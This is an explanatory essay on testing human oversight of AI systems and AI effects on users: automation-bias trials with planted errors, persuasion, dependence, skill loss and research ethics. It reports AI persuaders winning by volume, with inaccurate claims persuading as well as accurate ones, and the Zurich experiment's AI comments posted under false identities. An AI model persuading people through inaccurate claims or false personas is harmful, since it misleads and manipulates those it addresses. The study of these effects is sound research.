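Qazi, Ali and colleagues came close to this design in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They asked 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed training in AI to diagnose six written cases with recommendations from GPT-4o available. For a randomly assigned half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical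 adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 21).

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on each by about 28 points, a large drop for people who had been taught about the technology's limits. But the errors were far more frequent than a good model's would be, and the doctors had written cases and no patient to examine. Both groups had AI recommendations, so the trial also can't show whether doctors did worse with an unreliable model than they would have with no model.

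In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a supervised AI system worked well. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which software scored the risk and most scans went to only one radiologist. A radiologist still made every decision. In results published in 2026, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers and standard screening detected 73.8%. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, and screening with AI required 44% fewer readings.

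These figures correspond to the two rates in the programmers' example, but they measure the whole process instead of the human check. The investigators found the missed cancers by following the women until their next screening, about two years later, so they didn't need to plant errors. The trial is strong evidence for that combination of software, radiologists and workflow. It is weaker evidence of how often radiologists corrected the software's mistakes, which a hospital would want to know before buying a cheaper product that made more of them.

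In the Kenyan trial of decision support, by contrast, clinicians often failed to follow good advice. The warnings most relevant to supervision are the 82 out of 1,000 that experts did not rate as safe and appropriate. If clinicians rejected nearly all of these, they were exercising some judgement, but if they followed them as often as the good warnings, they were responding to something other than the quality of the advice.

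### When people get used to the system

Most of these trials measure the effect of AI in a single session or its average over the whole trial. Wang and Baiocchi argue that the effect of AI advice changes as people see more of it, and that investigators should estimate the immediate effect and the habituation effect separately. The immediate effect is the difference AI makes to people using it for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have had it all along and people who have just received it. The two add up to the global effect, which is the difference between constant use and no use.

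Suppose that in the sixth week of a trial, radiologists without AI catch 70% of tumours, those who receive AI that day catch 82%, and those who have had it since the first week catch 66%. The immediate effect is a gain of 12 percentage points, the habituation effect is a loss of 16, and the global effect is a loss of four. Based on a one-day trial, a hospital might have adopted a system that leaves radiologists catching fewer tumours by the sixth week than they would without it. People can also do worse at first and better once they have learned when to trust the advice. In that case, practice before real use would help.

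Many trials switch AI on and off at random from one decision to the next. This is efficient, but nobody in such a trial experiences constant use. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error in the estimated effect on accuracy, using a simple model of growing automation bias. In a long trial, the error is −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β, where p is the share of decisions made with AI, μ is how often the AI system is right, and β is how much constant exposure raises people's agreement with the system. If p is 0.5, μ is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the trial underestimates the effect by eight percentage points.

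In this model, automation bias means that people agree more with all the advice, good and bad, as they get used to the system. When 90% of the advice is right, this habituation raises overall accuracy by 16 points but lowers accuracy on the wrong advice by 20 points. An organization tracking only its average results would see steady improvement while its staff became worse at catching wrong advice, which is what they were there to do. Testers therefore need to measure the catch rate for wrong advice both early and late, and report it separately.

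To separate the effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some people always have AI, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. In their simulations of automation bias, the design needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than switching at random when habituation was strong, and more than about 3,700 when it was weak. They also assume an unchanging system that gives a single recommendation, which excludes most chatbots. In a smaller trial, researchers could still plant the same number of errors in the first week and the sixth, and have a few people start using AI in the sixth for comparison.

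### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. The article specifically requires that they be enabled to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

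Neither article requires a trial with human participants. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but those metrics don't have to include how many errors an overseer catches. A provider could test its model alone, add a stop button, put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, and argue that it has complied. The doctors in Pakistan had received much more instruction than that. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that users would need guidance and training to know when to override an AI system. Whether a given course achieves this also needs testing.

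For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each would miss 30% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 9%. If they tend to miss the same ones, for example because the resemblance is striking, the figure could be close to 30%. A trial with planted false matches would measure how many both people miss.

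The aviation rule is stricter in one respect, because it requires manufacturers to show the regulator that a trained crew can do the job. European regulators and standards bodies could ask for something similar without new legislation. They could treat oversight as "effective" only if the provider reports how many planted errors typical users catch, and how many correct outputs they reject, at the workload the provider recommends.

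## Testing what the system does to its users

Someone who works with an AI system for months may adopt its opinions, rely on it for company or lose the ability to do the work alone. To detect such changes, investigators have to measure the same people at least twice, before and after they use the system.

Measuring participants beforehand reduces the number a trial needs. People differ in their opinions or loneliness far more than a month with a chatbot is likely to change them, and those differences add noise to the results. If scores before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier score removes 64% of the variance (0.8²), so the trial needs only about 36% as many participants.

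A before-and-after comparison can't show what caused a change. People may join a study of loneliness when they feel especially lonely, and many of them would feel better a month later anyway. A control group followed over the same weeks accounts for this improvement, but investigators still have to decide what its members do during that time, because a daily routine and a researcher's interest may also help people.

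Suppose that loneliness, on a 100-point scale, falls by two points among people who do nothing special, by five among people who write a diary for ten minutes a day, and by six among people who spend those ten minutes with a chatbot. A health service with no other help to offer would care that the chatbot group improved by four points more than the group that did nothing. Someone who wants to know whether the chatbot itself does anything would compare it with the diary, and there the difference is only one point.

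### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) controlled for time and attention by giving the control group a conversation too. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four pre-registered experiments with nearly 7,000 people from an online survey panel. In the three political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for typically about 14 minutes with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

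| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary panel members | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the proposals everyone would argue about, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they were still about four points behind the AI.

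The investigators then slowed the AI to the debaters' pace, with messages of about 50 words and a delay of about 90 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without these limits, the AI averaged 294 words per message, replied in under a second, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 with them. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

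This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from how much it could write, though the limits changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The test also slowed the human persuaders by preventing them from pasting in text or typing before their partner had replied. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might do better. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person, a form of blinding that most chatbot trials can't manage, but some probably guessed that they were talking to an AI when 300 words appeared at once.

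The idea of counting claims came from an earlier trial, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), which tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. It found that prompting a model to supply facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, and that methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The trial mainly compared models and prompts, so it didn't establish whether AI could be more persuasive than a skilled person.

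### What a shift in opinion is worth

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. About two thirds of those from the political experiments responded, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it shows that the change measured minutes after a conversation can be about seven times as large as the change that remains months later.

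The immediate figure could still be the relevant one if people act soon after a conversation, such as when someone talks to a chatbot the day before voting in a referendum. The follow-up can't show how much of the effect would last until the vote, because most of the loss might have happened in the first day or gradually over several months. Additional surveys after a day and after a week would have helped to settle this.

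People may also change their opinion without acting on it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so their fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

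The AI's effect was a little over three times the canvassers', but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7-pence gap between the two (interval 11.3 to 18.1) is a more reliable summary. When the same people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. That matters less for a charity than for a political party, because the charity keeps the first donation even if the donor's enthusiasm fades. It also matters less for a fraudster, who needs to convince the victim only once.

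A donation is a better measure than a survey answer because it costs the participant money. But the money came from a bonus the participants had only just received, and the canvassers were probably more used to talking than typing. A £1 gift is also weak evidence that someone would set up a monthly direct debit.

Both kinds of outcome also leave out how hard it is to get people to listen, since these participants were paid about £12 an hour to hold the conversation. If only 2% of voters would spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot, a shift of 12.9 points among them would move the average across all voters by about a quarter of a point. Many people already consult chatbots about politics, so the share could be much higher for a popular assistant whose maker wanted to promote a view.

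### Emotional dependence

Dependence develops over repeated use, so testing for it takes longer than testing for persuasion, which may need only one conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 adults. The MIT Media Lab describes the trial as pre-registered and designed to identify causes.

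The investigators asked each participant to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice. They also randomly assigned people to discuss anything they liked, a daily personal topic or a daily impersonal one. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

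The nine combinations of chatbot and topic had no statistically significant effect on any of these four outcomes. About 327 people used each version of the chatbot, so the trial could probably have detected an average difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. This is reasonable evidence that the choice between text and voice made no large difference at this level of use.

People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned to. This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the extra minutes. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or loneliness may lead them to use the chatbot more. Adjusting for how lonely participants were at the start only partly solves this problem. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more as a result, and the first questionnaire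 would have been too early to record the change.

The March 2025 version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. That analysis adjusted for minutes of use, but the type of chatbot itself affected use, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Among people who spent six minutes a day, the analysis was therefore comparing fairly typical voice users with unusually keen text users. Random assignment does not make those groups comparable, and the revised paper does not repeat the claim.

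Other gaps in the design limit what we can learn about harm from the trial. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but every participant had a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could have caused the drop, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. They also first measured dependence after a week of use, so anyone who became attached within days would have started with a high score and shown little change. Even then, scores averaged only 1.45 on a scale of 1 to 5, and an average that low could easily hide a few people who became badly dependent.

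Heavy use also correlates with better outcomes in some studies and worse outcomes in others. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a seven-day study with a control group, loneliness fell more among people who sent more messages to a companion chatbot. The result was barely significant (P = 0.046). The investigators had not assigned the number of messages either, so people who enjoyed the chatbot may have both felt better and written more.

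Investigators can avoid this problem by assigning the dose. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute did something close to this in a trial released in late 2025. They randomly assigned people to versions of a model adjusted to be more or less relationship-seeking. Attachment was strongest at a moderate level, which a trial comparing only the warmest and coldest models could have missed. A month of use brought no clear benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

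### Skill with the system and skill without it

A trial of how an AI system affects its users' skills needs to test them without the system, which most trials of AI don't do. Suppose half of the council's staff write their briefings with an assistant for six months. Their marks at the end show how well they write with its help. To find out whether their own skills have changed, the council has to take the assistant away for a day and give everyone the same briefing to write. It could also lend the assistant to the control group on another day, to see whether six months of practice had made the first group better at using it.

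A study can measure how AI affects learning by randomly assigning students to take a course with or without AI, then comparing the two groups' marks on an unaided exam. Comparing students' AI-assisted coursework with their unaided exams can't isolate this effect, because the coursework mark measures the student and the AI together. It would exceed the exam mark even if AI had no effect on learning.

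*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done for Anthropic, compared software engineers who worked with an AI assistant to others who worked without one. According to Anthropic, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used the programming language Python weekly for more than a year but did not know Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that handle several jobs at once. After a warm-up, they built two features with Trio and then took a quiz.

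InfoQ (2026) reported that the AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant, and averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group that had coded by hand. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which is worrying because finding faults is much of what a programmer does when supervising AI-written code.

Shen and Tamkin report an effect of 0.738 standard deviations (P = 0.01). If the groups were about equal in size, those figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 30 percentage points for the 17-point gap. The direction of the effect is fairly well established for this task, but its size is still uncertain.

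Engineers who asked the AI for explanations or put conceptual questions to it learned more than those who had it write the code. This is only a correlation, because the engineers chose how to use the AI, and curious people may learn more anyway. A trial could test whether the type of use matters by assigning some people an assistant that explains and others one that hands over code. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did something similar with high school mathematics students and GPT-4. According to The Slow Panic, a newsletter, students practised better with either a general assistant or a tutor designed to guide them. Once the systems were taken away, students who had used the general assistant scored 17% below the control group, while those who had used the tutor showed no such loss.

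Employers want to know what happens over months of work, but a quiz at the end of one session measures only what people have just learned. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and researchers at Google studied the longer-term effects with patent lawyers. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the study's registration, describes two rounds of tests three months apart, in which lawyers would draft part of a patent and criticize two existing drafts. Expert raters would score the work without knowing who had AI. The AI group would also receive training and use the tool in its everyday work between the rounds.

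The trial's final sample was 133 lawyers at 11 US firms, according to The Signal, a newsletter that summarized the results in September 2026. The quality of work by lawyers using AI was 0.34 standard deviations higher than the control group's after ten days and 0.38 higher after 90. When everyone worked unaided, the lawyers who had been using AI still did better, by 0.32 standard deviations. This lasting benefit was concentrated among senior lawyers, at 0.45, while junior lawyers had more good results and more poor ones.

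This is some evidence against the idea that AI always erodes skill, but the unaided gap of 0.32 standard deviations could be partly or wholly luck. The registration planned two people with AI for every one without, and at that ratio chance alone would typically shift the gap by about 0.18 standard deviations before any adjustment for earlier scores. The contrast between seniors and juniors is even less certain. The lawyers with AI had also received training in using it for patent drafting, which may have taught them something about drafting. The registration lists quality, time and satisfaction as the main outcomes and doesn't spell out an unaided test for the AI group.

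The engineers were learning something new, and the AI could do the part they needed to practise, whereas the senior lawyers already knew how to draft a patent and could judge the tool's output. If this difference explains the results, an office could see its experienced staff improve while its trainees fell behind, and a trial that reported only the average would not reveal the problem.

The design of an AI tool can matter more than whether students have access to one. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that instructors built for their own courses, such as coaches that ask questions and simulated clients to interview. Classes were randomly assigned to introduce the tools at once or a term later. The study covered 7,200 students and measured learning mostly with supervised written exams. Scores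 rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes with the tools (interval 0.06 to 0.59).

The problem of attention applies here to the teachers. An instructor who spends weeks redesigning a course, with technical support from researchers, might improve it without any AI. A control group of instructors who redesigned their courses with the same support but no AI would have separated the effect of the AI from that of the redesign and support. The investigators also excluded classes whose teaching or exams changed substantially during the study, and those whose exams allowed AI. If the new tools prompted some of these changes, the remaining classes may no longer be a fair comparison. The result is still a useful correction to the claim that AI in education is inherently harmful.

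### Dose, delayed harm and vulnerable users

Drug developers test several doses because the same substance can be useless at one, helpful at another and poisonous at a third. Most trials of AI's effects on users have tested only one level of use, and a low one. The persuasion experiments used a conversation of about 14 minutes. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. The people who cause most concern may talk to an AI companion for hours.

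Investigators can assign heavy chatbot users to cut back, whereas few ethics committees would let them assign lonely people to hours of use. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those users spent more time with friends and family and reported slightly higher well-being. The same design would show whether heavy chatbot use causes loneliness, at least among people willing to stop for a month. Some might feel worse at first because they missed the chatbot, so investigators would need to keep measuring after the break.

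Drug regulators also expect long-term evidence. A 1994 international guideline on drugs for long-term use in non-life-threatening conditions suggests that about 1,500 people should have taken a drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. The trial with the engineers lasted one session, the chatbot trial four weeks and the lawyers' trial three months. The persuasion study followed people for longer, but after a single set of conversations, so it can't show whether daily conversations would maintain an opinion or gradually strengthen it.

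Rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot causes a serious crisis in one user in 10,000. A trial with 981 people would have only a 9% chance of including one such case, but among 300 million users there would be 30,000. The people at risk may also be the least likely to take part. The chatbot trial's participants began with moderate loneliness, and most had never used a companion chatbot. Drug trials have often excluded vulnerable people too, including children and pregnant women, but a regulator can restrict a drug's use in these groups until researchers have studied its effects on them. A general-purpose chatbot usually reaches adults in a mental health crisis on the day of its release.

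Drug companies keep looking for harm after approval, when many more people are taking the drug. AI companies could do the same after release, using a comparison group. When a company adds long-term memory or a warmer voice to a chatbot, it could choose at random which consenting users get the feature first, make the others wait six months, and survey both groups about loneliness and dependence during that time. Usage logs alone would show that the first group talked to the chatbot more, which the company might count as a success even if those users had become lonelier or more dependent.

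## Protecting participants and bystanders

A trial that tests whether a chatbot harms people may harm some of its participants. Other tests put outsiders at risk, for example by teaching a participant a dangerous skill. Medicine has long had rules about which of these risks investigators may take, and most university researchers work under some version of them. Much of the testing that AI companies do falls outside those rules.

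### What an ethics board reviews

Ethics boards in the United States apply a federal regulation called the Common Rule. A board needs at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. It can approve a study only if the investigators have kept the risks as low as a sound design allows, the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and participants are chosen fairly. It also checks the plans for obtaining consent, protecting privacy and, where necessary, monitoring participants' safety.

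Before people agree to take part, investigators must tell them that the study is research, what it is for, how long it lasts and what they will do. The consent form must also cover the foreseeable risks and benefits, any alternatives, who will see the data, whom to contact, and the right to refuse or leave without penalty. For an AI trial, it should also specify whether the company will read the conversations or train models on them, and what staff will do if someone mentions suicide. In the laboratory trial with beginners, Hong and colleagues told recruits that anyone who left would still be paid for the time they had worked, and that there was a bonus for finishing. Such a bonus is reasonable in a laboratory course, but in a trial that might distress people, a large one could persuade someone who ought to leave to stay.

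Full disclosure can ruin a study. For example, researchers can't measure whether doctors catch an AI system's errors if the doctors already know which answers are wrong. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception if the study is valuable enough to justify it and no honest method would work, but it forbids deceiving people about a procedure likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Researchers must then debrief participants by explaining the deception, preferably as soon as each person finishes, and must let them withdraw their data. A milder option is to ask people beforehand to agree that they may be misled about the study's purpose. The Common Rule exempts many brief, harmless experiments on adults who have agreed to this, probably including many one-session chatbot studies.

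Debriefing does not always undo the deception. In an experiment published in 1975, Lee Ross and colleagues gave people invented scores on a test of telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then told them the scores were invented. People given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than people given low scores did. The gap mostly disappeared when the experimenters also explained how false impressions can outlast the evidence for them. After a persuasion trial, investigators should therefore correct each false claim the AI system made, explain that false impressions can persist, and ask the original question again to see whether the correction worked.

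### Tests that no board has to review

The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and separate rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices. In *Human Subjects Research*, Waters says formal oversight is often required in healthcare, education and federally funded research, and is good practice elsewhere. A company that gives half of its users a warmer chatbot usually doesn't need approval from an ethics board.

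A Facebook experiment shows how a study can go ahead without a university ethics review. For a week in January 2012, the company changed how many emotional posts appeared in the feeds of 689,003 users, to see whether moods spread. Cornell University's ethics board decided that it didn't need to review the work, because the university's researchers saw only results from data that Facebook had already collected. The journal that published the study later expressed concern that users might not have been able to consent or opt out, but accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule.

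Suspected harm is a better reason to require outside review than random assignment is. Defenders of company experiments point out that Facebook could have changed every user's feed without asking anyone, and would then have learned nothing about the effect. It does seem odd to demand consent for comparing two versions but not for imposing one of them on everybody. This defence works when a company has good reason to think both versions are acceptable, but it is much weaker when the test is meant to find out whether one of them makes people dependent or delusional.

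The European Union's AI Act protects participants in some AI tests. Under Article 60, providers of many high-risk systems can test them in real-world conditions before sale only if they have an approved plan, obtain informed consent in most cases, and ensure that the system's decisions can be reversed or disregarded. A chatbot for general conversation would not normally count as high-risk.

### One volunteer first

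Drug developers learned to expose people in stages partly through a disaster. On 13 March 2006, at a private research unit in London's Northwick Park Hospital, eight healthy men received infusions in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Six received the drug and two a placebo. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the infusions were ten minutes apart, and the last man given the drug received it an hour after the first.

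Symptoms began one to two hours after each dose, so there was almost no chance to learn from the first man before treating the others. All six were in critical care 12 to 16 hours after their infusions. They survived, but one lost fingers and toes, according to NIBSC, the UK's institute for biological standards. Waiting a few hours after the first dose would probably have limited the injuries to one person.

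The developer, TeGenero, had foreseen the type of reaction that occurred, a sudden flood of immune-signalling chemicals. A response to the ethics committee on TeGenero's notepaper said the risk was low but could not be completely excluded. The committee asked about the volunteers' pay, screening for tuberculosis and an information sheet that was too technical. Neither the committee nor the drug regulator's medical assessor questioned a plan to dose eight people within two hours. The volunteers' information sheet said that dosing would be staggered "for practical reasons".

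Animal tests had given little warning. *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's history, says that a mild release of the same chemicals in monkeys should have prompted more caution, and that the starting dose, based on what seemed safe in animals, was dangerously wrong. Tests of a chatbot on simulated users could mislead in the same way if real people are vulnerable to something the simulation leaves out.

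The official inquiry, led by Gordon Duff, made 22 recommendations in December 2006. One, reported by Pharmaceutical Technology, was to treat volunteers one at a time, with enough time between them to watch for reactions. European regulators issued a guideline in 2007 and revised it after a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes, France, in 2016, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. Staff there had given the rest of the group another dose the morning after the first man went to hospital.

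The current version is the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), in force since February 2018. Normally, one person in each group receives the drug first, sometimes alongside one person on placebo. The investigators then wait for a period that depends on how the drug behaves and how uncertain they are about it, and review the results before treating the rest of the group. They also review each group's results before starting the next group.

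Stopping rules, written before the trial begins, specify what will halt it. In trials with healthy volunteers, dosing must stop after a single serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after severe but less dangerous reactions in two people in the same group. Investigators can add time for review, but they need a formal amendment to shorten it. They check the exposure limit against the most exposed individual, not the group's average.

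The guideline is weaker on independence, because it only recommends that sponsors consider including outside experts in the group that reviews safety. Large, later-stage drug trials often have a fully independent monitoring board, which is the better model for an AI company testing its own product.

The Royal Statistical Society also recommended insurance for all healthy volunteers and a standard of consent it called "open protocol, hidden allocation", under which participants would learn everything about the design except which treatment they were getting. As far as the Society knew, nobody had explicitly told the TGN1412 volunteers that only two in eight would receive the placebo. Most AI trials could adopt this consent standard at no cost.

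### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers, usually to study a disease or test a vaccine. In May 2020, the World Health Organization published eight criteria for COVID-19 challenge trials, including a strong scientific justification, benefits that outweigh the risks, public consultation, specialized independent review, careful choice of participants and rigorous consent. Investigators generally also want either an effective treatment or volunteers who are unlikely to become seriously ill, and they isolate the volunteers to avoid infecting others.

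Ben Killingley and colleagues reported the first COVID-19 challenge trial in 2022. They put a very small dose of the virus into the noses of 36 unvaccinated people aged 18 to 29 with no sign of earlier infection. The volunteers stayed in a London hospital for at least two weeks, and follow-up lasted a year. At first, the investigators gave an antiviral drug to those who became infected, as a precaution, but stopped after a review of the early results.

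Two volunteers turned out to have antibodies already. Of the other 34, 18 caught the virus and 16 of those had mild to moderate symptoms. None became seriously ill, although a few had not fully recovered their sense of smell after three months.

Eighteen infections without a serious case are consistent with a true risk as high as 15%, so the trial's results alone could not have shown that it was safe. The investigators relied on evidence from millions of natural infections, which showed that young, healthy adults rarely became severely ill. AI researchers have much less evidence of this kind.

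### Trials that could cause false belief, dependence or delusion

Trials that might produce a false belief come closest to meeting these conditions. Investigators can choose a trivial subject, keep the exposure short, and correct the belief within minutes. A false claim about the height of a bridge is easier to justify than one about a vaccine, even if the vaccine claim makes a more interesting study.

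Dependence is harder to detect, because it takes weeks to develop and someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may feel better and ask for more time with it. Investigators therefore can't wait for complaints. They need to check participants' sleep, work and contact with friends, and perhaps ask a relative chosen by the participant. Ending access abruptly may also hurt participants. When the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users described something like grief. A trial should therefore end access gradually and continue to check on people afterwards.

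Nobody should try to cause delusions in volunteers. Researchers do not know how often chatbots contribute to delusions or who is susceptible, and a person who is losing touch with reality may no longer be able to decide to withdraw. Researchers can instead give the system scripted conversations in which a user becomes steadily more deluded, and have clinicians judge its replies. They can also use the proxy tasks that Schwartz and Waters proposed.

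For dependence, a staged trial of a companion chatbot might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Stage | Participants | Use | Check before going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 adults with no history of psychosis or severe depression, starting with one | 10 minutes a day for a week | Clinical interviews, then two weeks' wait |
| 2 | 40 similar adults | 30 minutes a day for a month | Interviews, then a month's wait |
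| 3 | 1,000 similar adults, half without the chatbot | 30 minutes a day for two months | Independent board compares the arms every two weeks |
| 4 | Existing users at higher risk | Their usual chatbot or a more cautious version | Regular contact with a clinician |

The stopping rule has to change as the groups grow. Suppose one adult in 200 has a serious mental health crisis in any given month, whether or not they use a chatbot. With eight participants, a rule that halts the trial after one crisis would have about a 4% chance of causing a false alarm each month. With 1,000 participants, about five would have a crisis anyway, so the same rule would almost certainly stop the trial even if the chatbot were harmless.

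The board in a large trial therefore has to compare the arms. If 12 people with the chatbot and three without it have had a crisis, chance alone would produce a split at least that bad for the chatbot only about 2% of the time. The board needs a stricter threshold than usual because each repeated look at the data adds another opportunity for a false alarm. But it should not wait for the certainty that a journal would require before publishing a claim of harm.

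### Leaving out the people most at risk

Excluding vulnerable people from stages 1 to 3 protects those the chatbot could hurt most. Some of them may also be less able to weigh the risks or refuse to take part. For example, a lonely teenager who is offered an affectionate chatbot and money is not in a good position to say no. The Common Rule requires extra safeguards for children and for people with impaired decision-making.

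The objection to excluding vulnerable people from trials is that the product will reach them anyway. The first large trials of COVID-19 vaccines excluded pregnant women, who were more likely than other women of their age to become severely ill with the disease. When the vaccines arrived, doctors had little evidence to offer pregnant women, many of whom stayed unvaccinated. In October 2021, NHS England said that about one in five of the COVID-19 patients who had needed a lung-bypass machine since July were unvaccinated pregnant women. Exclusion from the trials was only one reason that many stayed unvaccinated, but it made it easier for rumours to spread.

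OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial of 1,000 randomly chosen users would include fewer than one such person on average, so ending their exclusion from trials would achieve little by itself. Researchers would have to recruit them deliberately, and the objection to excluding them is strong enough that they should.

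Trials can include vulnerable people without giving them a risky product. Stage 4 recruits people who already use chatbots and offers some of them a more cautious version, so it exposes nobody to more risk than before. The same reasoning supports trials that pay heavy users to cut back. These trials can't show how chatbots would affect vulnerable people who have never used one, but that is a reasonable limitation to accept.

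### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on members of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The members did not know they were in an experiment, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI-generated comments. The researchers posted more than 1,700 such comments, some under false identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, they first used another model to guess the person's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. They falsely told that model that the users had given informed consent.

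A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024. According to the university, the committee called this part exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. The forum's moderators said that the researchers later switched to personalized arguments without consulting the committee again.

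The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, and that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first argued that the risks had been minimal and that suppressing the findings would therefore be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

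A draft claimed that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. This would be hard to interpret even without the ethical problems, because the researchers could not tell whether the users they persuaded were adults, or whether some were bots.

Deception is hard to defend when researchers can answer nearly the same question with people who have consented. The claim that consent would have ruined the test is partly right, since people who know they are being studied may argue differently. But OpenAI had already used posts from the same forum to compare AI and human arguments, with paid evaluators and without posting anything. Hackenburg and colleagues later recruited thousands of people who had agreed to be in a study, and didn't tell them whether their partner was human.

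### Danger to people outside the test

Ethics boards are mainly responsible for protecting research participants. Under the Common Rule, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board can therefore approve a biology trial without considering whether the results would help an attacker, so someone else has to assess that risk.

A trial that tests dangerous skills may also teach them to participants. Hong and colleagues limited this risk by using unconnected tasks and harmless materials, such as human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens. Some participants still improved their laboratory skills, but university courses teach the same skills to thousands of students every year. The risk would be much greater in a trial that trained experts on the one step they did not know how to do.

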